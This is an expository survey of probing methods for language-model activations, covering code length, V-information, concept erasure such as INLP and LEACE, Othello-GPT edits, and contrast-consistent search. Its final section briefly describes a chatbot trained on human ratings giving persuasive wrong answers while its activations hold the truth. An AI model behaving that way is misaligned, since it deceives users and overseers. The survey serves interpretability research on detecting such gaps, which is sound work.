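Two probes can reach the same accuracy even when one task is harder to learn than the other. Suppose each activation is a single number, with 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat", −1 for "eat" and −2 for "run". The real tags are noun for positive numbers and verb for negative ones. The control task assigns tags at random, and here it makes "dog" and "eat" verbs and "cat" and "run" nouns. The probe estimates the probability of a tag as (times the tag was seen on similar examples + 1) / (similar examples seen + 2). For the real tags, examples can count as similar if they have the same sign. The sign doesn't help predict the random tags, so in the control task only examples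 of the same word can count as similar.

| Labels sent | Real tags: probability | Real tags: bits | Random tags: probability | Random tags: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, run | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| cat, eat | 2/3 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| dog, run, cat, eat | 3/4 | 1.66 | 2/3 | 2.34 |
| Total | | 4.83 | | 6.34 |

In the last block, both probes always give the correct tag the higher probability, so both are 100% accurate. But training on "dog" helps a probe predict the real tag of "cat" and not the random one, so the random tags take 1.5 more bits to encode. Without a model, either set would take 8 bits.

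The other method, the variational code, includes the probe in the message. It treats each weight as a range of plausible values, and weights that need little precision take few bits to encode. Training minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the probe and the labels. Voita and Titov applied both codes to an MLP probe on ELMo, using about 950,000 part-of-speech tags and Hewitt and Liang's control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first contextual layer.

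| Measure | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 91.9% |
| Variational code | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| Online code | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

The accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode as the real ones. Without a model, either set would need about 5,100 kilobits. Training with the variational code also removes units that a probe doesn't need. Probes that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. This avoids the manual search for a suitable probe size that Hewitt and Liang had to do.

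Code length was also more stable than accuracy. On ELMo's context-free layer, accuracy was higher for the control labels than for the real tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was always shorter for the real tags. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second contextual layers reversed between two random seeds, but the code was consistently shorter for the first layer, at 85 kilobits compared with 103 for the second.

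Other baselines are still needed when probes are measured by description length. In a second experiment, with more part-of-speech data, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that had the same trained word vectors but random weights in the layers above. The variational code took 483 kilobits to encode the tags from the word vectors alone, 273 from the first random layer and 209 from the first trained one. More than three-quarters of the saving came from adding context through random weights, and the rest came from training ELMo's upper layers.

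Code length also depends on the size of the dataset, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. In their example, the input is a string of random bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the raw string, and the other is the label itself, sometimes flipped. Suppose the string has 100 bits and 10% of the labels are flipped. With the noisy label, every example adds 0.47 bits to the code, while an ideal learner with the raw string needs about 100 bits in total and then predicts perfectly. The noisy label gives the shorter code up to about 210 examples, and the raw string does after that. Whitney and colleagues therefore recommended fixing a target loss and measuring how hard it is to learn a predictor that reaches it.

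*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) adapts the online code to a similar problem in fine-tuning, where training may draw out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. The method takes the online code length and subtracts the bits the final model would need to encode the labels of the same number of new examples. The difference estimates how much generalisable information the model absorbed from the labels. It is near zero if every example has its own random label, but not for control-task tags, because each word keeps the same tag wherever it recurs.

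### Information that a given probe can use

Description length combines two kinds of difficulty: how complex a probe has to be and how many examples it needs. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, isolated the first. They start by choosing a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is then the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

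H_V(T | R) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(t | r)

V-information, or usable information, is the reduction from the best guess without the activation:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the two can differ greatly. Suppose again that a property holds when two coordinates have the same sign, and that the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally common. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The best linear probe assigns a probability of 0.5 every time, so the linear V-information is 0. If V contains MLP probes that can compute whether the signs match, the V-information is 1 bit.

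V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text in Shannon's sense, but decrypting it makes that information usable to a reader with limited computing power. A language model's layers can similarly make information usable to a linear probe. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. If the family of allowed predictors is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

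Hewitt and colleagues used this theory to answer the data-processing argument. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that looking for syntax in activations makes little sense, but Hewitt and colleagues concluded that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They treat the choice of a probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property. This settles the dispute about probe size better than either side had done. A large probe and a linear probe estimate different quantities, so a researcher should choose between them according to the hypothesis being tested. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same approach to comparisons between representations.

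Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original critics, took a similar approach in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They acknowledged that the earlier analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, where "there is no point in using pre-trained functions". Their new measure is how much an activation improves the predictions of a learner that has seen a given number of examples. With very few examples, the learner overfitted, so its predictions from BERT's activations were worse than predictions from tag frequencies alone. As the number of examples grows, the measure converges to V-information.

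### What a linear probe's success says about a model

If a linear probe predicts a property well on new text, some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates tracks that property, at least on text like the test set. This is a nontrivial fact about how the model arranges information, despite the data-processing argument. The arrangement may also affect the model's later computation. A transformer layer begins by multiplying activations by weight matrices, so the next layer could compute much the same sum in a single step.

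Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the restriction to linear methods matters. They studied a method that maps a model's activations onto the variables of a proposed algorithm, then checks whether changing the activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task. In practice, flexible nonlinear maps fit perfectly even on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, so with no limit on the map the method could not distinguish a trained model from a random one. On a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after full training.

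A linear probe's success is still weak evidence that the model learned the property, unless the probe does clearly better than it would on the word vectors or on layers with random weights. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the property in usable form either, because the model's own nonlinear layers could easily decode a pattern like the four-point example above.

Ease of extraction also depends on what is extracting the information. A researcher with labels can search for a weighted sum of activations that predicts a chosen property, but the model's later layers have fixed weights and may not use that sum. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

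## Whether the model uses what a probe can decode

Two studies from 2020 looked for information that a model carries but does not use. In one, researchers trained models on data where a property could not help with the task. In the other study, other researchers removed a property from a trained model and measured how much its performance fell.

### Training models that have no use for tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. From MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense cannot help a model classify these pairs, because it never varies. They also built similar datasets in which every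 subject, or every object, was singular. They trained models on these datasets and, for comparison, trained the same kinds of model on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

They then froze each model and trained an MLP probe on its sentence vectors, using separate sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) that averages its activations over each sentence's words. Guessing would score 50%.

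| Property | Ordinary training data | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the model could have used the property. They were not memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probe's training sentences. The tense filter agreed with an existing benchmark's labels only about 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably got through. It is also unclear how much tense helps on ordinary MultiNLI, so perhaps neither model used it. Either way, we can't tell from a probe's score of 83% whether a model uses tense.

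Most of the information about tense came from GloVe, the set of static word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues instead trained the averaging network on all of MultiNLI from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. With random word vectors, holding tense constant again made little difference (63.07% against 63.75%).

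They also built an artificial task in which a network decides whether two strings of letters start with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but retained less information about the "c". A network with spare capacity may therefore keep useless information because nothing in training removes it.

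These were small networks trained for one narrow task. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and almost any property of a sentence helps with some prediction. Researchers therefore can't easily make tense useless to it, and have to test the trained model instead.

### Removing a property from BERT

If BERT relies on part of speech to predict words, deleting part-of-speech information from its activations should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an algorithm with three steps.

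1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction w, the new activation is h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. Its score w·h′ is always zero, so this probe can no longer distinguish any two activations.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and repeat, until a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.

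With 45 part-of-speech tags, each round can remove 45 directions, one per tag. Removing the tag information took 13 rounds and eliminated 585 of BERT-base's 768 directions. Elazar and colleagues applied the edit after BERT's last layer and then let BERT predict the word as usual.

Deleting three-quarters of an activation's directions could do harm whatever those directions contained. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions, and they counted a property as used only if removing it did more damage than the random removal. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94.12% on the data for the first three properties in the table and 94.00% on the data for the rest. Accuracy was high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

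| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
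| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Removing the 45 tags did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase starts did no damage, although a probe could read them with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, though six properties are too few to say much about the general relationship.

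The changes in individual predictions also suggest that BERT uses part of speech. In a version of the experiment that hid each word from BERT, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Such mistakes are expected from a model that lacks information about the hidden word's part of speech.

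The result for phrase starts has two limits. When the word was hidden, removing them lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%, compared with 57.46% for random directions. An edit after the last layer can also show only whether the final prediction step depends on the property. When Elazar and colleagues made the edit at earlier layers, again with the word hidden, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle of the network. BERT may use them there and no longer depend on them by the end.

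### What else the projection removes

INLP can also delete information unrelated to the chosen property. For dependency labels it removed all but 30 of the 768 directions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by adding the correct label back to the edited activation and retraining the prediction step. If only the label had been lost, accuracy should have recovered fully. It returned to 97.26% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.78% for dependency labels.

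The earlier toy model shows how this happens. Tense adds (1, 0) or (−1, 0) to an activation, formality adds (2, 2) or (−2, −2), and the best linear probe for tense reads the direction (1, −1). The table shows the effects of removing that direction and of two alternatives.

| Sentence | Original | First round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, formal | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
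| Past, informal | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Present, formal | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Present, informal | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

After one round of INLP, the past-tense sentences still have a higher average than the present-tense ones, and a new probe with a well-placed cut-off can classify three of the four correctly. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which leaves every activation at (0, 0) and erases formality along with tense. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a general proof that this kind of removal can fail.

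Mean projection removes the difference of means instead, here (2, 0). One step makes the two tenses indistinguishable and leaves formality readable from the second coordinate. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), is more precise still. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − θ × v·(h − μ) / (v·θ), with v = Σ⁻¹θ

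Here θ is the difference of means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the toy model, v points along (1, −1). LEACE therefore measures tense along the direction that classifies it best and subtracts it along the direction in which tense changes the activation. This leaves exactly the contribution of formality. The average squared change to the activations is 1, compared with 5 for mean projection and 9 for two rounds of INLP.

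LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. It makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, of any linear edit with a constant shift that provides this guarantee. It works by making the class averages equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages match. For example, if one class scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other always scores 0, both average 0, but the first class scores lower in two out of three comparisons.

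*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each removal; accuracy before removal was 94.12%. The first random control removes as many directions as INLP did, and the second removes as many as LEACE did.

| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
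|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

In this rerun, INLP needed 765 projections to remove the 45 tags, nearly as many as BERT has coordinates, and random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, INLP therefore gave no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE gave such evidence for all three. But removing the 45 tags with LEACE caused a drop of only 23 points, compared with 82 in the original experiment, so most of the original damage probably came from losing other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the test on phrase boundaries because the data was unavailable. The original phrase-boundary result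 is less vulnerable to this criticism, because losing other information can't easily make an important property look useless.

The choice of random control matters too. Elazar and colleagues matched the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Directions that separate common classes may account for more of an activation than random ones, so removing them may change it more. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales each random change to the same length as the one being tested.

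Correlated properties are a harder problem. If formal sentences were usually in the past tense, removing tense would also remove some information about formality, no matter how precise the method was. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a newer method called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and one chosen label, but researchers have to know in advance what to preserve.

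All these methods also leave nonlinear information in place, which later layers may be able to decode. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If removing a property from an early layer doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model may have recovered the property in later layers.

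### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Removal experiments can show that a model performs worse without some information. A stronger test is to change the information and predict exactly how the output should change. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with the game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them.

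Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Probes were then trained to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than on an untrained network. MLP probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

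The untrained network makes it less likely that the MLP probe worked out the board by itself, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises that possibility. The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues chose one square and changed the activation by gradient descent until the probe reported a different colour there:

h′ = h − α × (gradient of the probe's loss for the edited board)

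The step size α controls how far each step moves the activation. The edit was repeated from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the real board from earlier moves. If the edited board had N legal moves, these were compared with the model's top N predictions, and every wrong or missing move counted as an error. Without the edit, the model predicted moves for the real board, which led to 2.68 errors per case. The edit reduced this to 0.12.

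The probe had learned only disc positions, not which moves are legal, so the model's later layers must have worked out the new legal moves from the edited activations. The edit worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with errors falling from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore could not have been recalling another game that led to the same position.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then found that the linear probe had failed because the researchers chose the wrong labels. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached 75.0% accuracy, but linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and another is 1 when Black is to move and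 −1 when White is. A disc is black when the two signs match, and no linear probe can detect that pattern.

Adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer was enough to edit the board. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. So a probe can find a simple direction that the model uses. Researchers later used similar interventions on truth directions and to steer chatbots.

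The model's representation of the board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves could often be decoded at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also has shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty. Editing the represented board in those positions still changed the predictions, leaving an average of only 0.11 errors. Othello is also unusually easy to test, because its rules determine which moves are legal on an edited board, whereas few properties of ordinary text determine so exactly what should come next.

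Even when a direction affects the model's output, some of the information the probe uses from it may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of learned components and studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Removing components that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the probe's other top components changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

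### Harding's criteria for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding used experiments like these to define what it would take for a model to represent a property. The definition has three criteria, each with a test.

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property well on new examples is enough to show this.
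- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher makes the property harder to read from an activation, leaves other properties alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activation can be wrong about the property. If it is wrong in a particular case, correcting it should improve the output.

Requiring an edit to change the model's output in the expected way excludes many misleading results. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children", and a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The model should then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably affected tense rather than number.

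The third criterion allows a representation to explain a model's mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can edit the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

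Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An edit should make predictions of the property less certain for every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. INLP falls short of both requirements because it considers only linear probes and removes all the information they can read. A smaller reduction would be enough for the test, so INLP needlessly risks altering information about other properties.

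By these criteria, the phrase-start experiment establishes information but not use, at least for BERT's final step. The Othello experiments provide good evidence of both. They also come close to showing misrepresentation, since the edited activations encode a board that differs from the real one and the model chooses moves that fit the edited board.

Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and other philosophers may want different criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, so a finding on one task explains little about the model in general. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion. The first objection matters in practice, because a model might use a property when answering questions and ignore it when writing stories. But it also supports Harding's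 caution, since an experiment on one task can't show that the model uses the property on another.

### What the critics asked for

By 2021, a central criticism of probing was that a probe can decode a property the model doesn't use. Belinkov described this as a main limitation of the method in his review, but the evidence he collected was mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues edited a recurrent language model's activations using a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural. The edits had little effect on the model's predictions in general but made it better at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects. Lovering and colleagues found that models' predictions tended to follow properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length.

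Belinkov contrasted Giulianelli and colleagues' result with Elazar and colleagues' BERT experiments, but the two are compatible. The BERT experiments showed that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses a property, and Giulianelli and colleagues showed that probes can sometimes find one that it does use. Neither result lets a researcher tell from accuracy alone whether a model uses the property a probe finds.

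The critics mostly wanted probing to continue with better evidence. Belinkov recommended control tasks for properties of words, control datasets like the past-tense one for properties of sentences, and interventions for claims about use, though he did not expect every study to include all three. Elazar and colleagues asked for more scrutiny of causal claims and presented their method as an extension of probing. Ravichander and colleagues went furthest, writing that future work should "refine or move beyond the probing paradigm", but they still thought probes useful for finding out what information another system could get from a model's vectors. Belinkov also had practical doubts, since he knew of few cases in which a probing result had helped anyone build a better model.

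## Finding truth without labels

Probing revived in late 2022 with a new question, whether a model's activations contain information that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ratings from people who can't always tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one. Training then rewards persuasive errors, so the chatbot may give wrong answers even when its activations contain enough information to work out the right ones. A model trained to imitate human writing may similarly repeat common misconceptions.

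Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two agree wherever the judge is right, so a probe trained on human labels could be either. A probe that needs no labels might avoid the problem.

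### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that is trained without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Burns and colleagues expected few features in a model other than truth to follow this rule. The method has four steps.

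1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but the method doesn't know which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation of the last token in each.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the answer word itself.
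4. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, using a loss that contains no labels.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text probability p⁺ and the "No" text probability p⁻, the loss for the pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. A probe that always output 0 would have no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a much lower total loss, with a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04.

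CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". However, a probe that gives high probabilities to false statements can reach just as low a loss as one that gives them to true statements. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the better one, so the evaluation used labels in a small way, and accuracy could not fall below 50%. They also suggested a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one true and one false, joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side where the probe puts that statement is the false one.

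### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about a passage. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version of this baseline shifts the cut-off so that half the predictions fall on each answer, which helps because the datasets were balanced. The table also includes a logistic regression probe trained with labels and a simpler unlabelled method based on principal components.

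| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

Across five models, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by 4 points on average, but most of that gain came from T5, and without it the average would be slightly under 2 points. A sixth model, T0, was left out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The probe trained with labels beat CCS by 12.5 points, so CCS missed much of what a linear probe could extract.

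CCS also transferred well between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. CCS was therefore probably not just learning quirks of each dataset.

The experiment closest to the original question tried to make the models answer badly. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but there are several reasons for caution:

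- The other four models in the mean changed by about 3 points at most, and two of them improved.
- Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA rather than persuaded it to imitate false text.
- UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The CCS scores above come from the encoder. On the decoder's activations, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, so it was nearly as vulnerable as the output.

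The experiment shows that a probe can keep working when a model's answers get worse, but not that it can detect when a model is hiding the truth. Burns and colleagues noted that they had not tested CCS on lying or deception.

### Why any yes-or-no feature fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logical rule behind CCS doesn't single out truth. The table below illustrates why, using two probes on three questions. One probe tracks the truth, and the other tracks whether the question contains a digit. Each cell gives the probability for the "Yes" text, then for the "No" text.

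| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe | Digit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 7 an even number? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is ice hot? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every cell, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both probes have zero loss. But the digit probe gives "Yes" only for the question about 7.

The general proof works the same way. Let h be any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

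consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

answer = ½ (h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h

The three questions have eight possible patterns of answers, and all eight achieve zero loss. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only get close.)

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that imperfect probes have the same problem. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value reverses a probe's answer to any question, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. They corrected this by using the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss.

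These proofs don't show that CCS will learn the wrong feature. A linear probe can't produce every pattern of answers, and training may favour some patterns over others. To track digits, the probe has to score the "Yes" text higher when the question contains a digit and the "No" text higher when it doesn't. This is the matching-signs pattern, which a linear probe can read only if the model has already computed it. Truth has the same structure, since a text is true when its last word matches the correct answer. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which of these patterns the model computes and how prominent each one is.

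### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues next tested what CCS learns when the text contains another prominent feature. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and formed contrast pairs by calling each review "positive" or "negative". They added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text, choosing the word at random for each review. Label-free methods that had predicted sentiment well now scored about 50% on it. Methods based on principal components or clustering predicted the added word instead. CCS results varied across 50 random starting points, but many of its probes predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

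A more realistic version of the experiment introduced Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or the opposite. The unlabelled methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was weaker and was clear only when the text repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe may only have detected whether the word giving Alice's opinion matched the final word of the text, so the result does not show that the probe found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs.

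In a third experiment, the text never stated Alice's opinion of the example being tested. The task was to choose the topic of a passage, and earlier examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while the other unlabelled methods mostly remained accurate. It is useful for language models to represent what different people would say, and those opinions can be as logically consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic to the loss may therefore not help a probe tell them apart.

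This problem differs from the memorising that control tasks measure. CCS has no labels to memorise, so when it does well on new questions, that is mostly because of information in the activations. But without labels to specify which property the probe should predict, many features can achieve a low loss, and a researcher can find out which one the probe learned only by comparing its answers with labels. CCS also depends on human choices made before training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it still needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

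### Why principal components do nearly as well

Burns and colleagues' simpler method subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. It then classifies each question by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. The method uses no probabilities and no explicit rule of logic, yet its mean accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

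Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair with scores of 3 and −3 contributes 9 + 9 + 18 = 36, while a pair with scores of 3 and 3 contributes nothing. Looking for the direction of greatest variance therefore rewards much the same thing as the CCS loss.

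Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the CCS loss in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% without the consistency loss and to 60% without the confidence loss. On Amazon reviews, a probe trained with the confidence loss alone scored 94%, about the same as full CCS. The consistency loss, which expresses the logical rule most directly, therefore contributed least. The confidence loss prevents answers of 0.5, and Schouten and Bloem found that it also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance.

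The two methods are not always interchangeable, though. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the full stop after the answer, the top principal component scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scored between 92% and 98%. In those cases, the most variable direction wasn't related to truth, and CCS found a different one.

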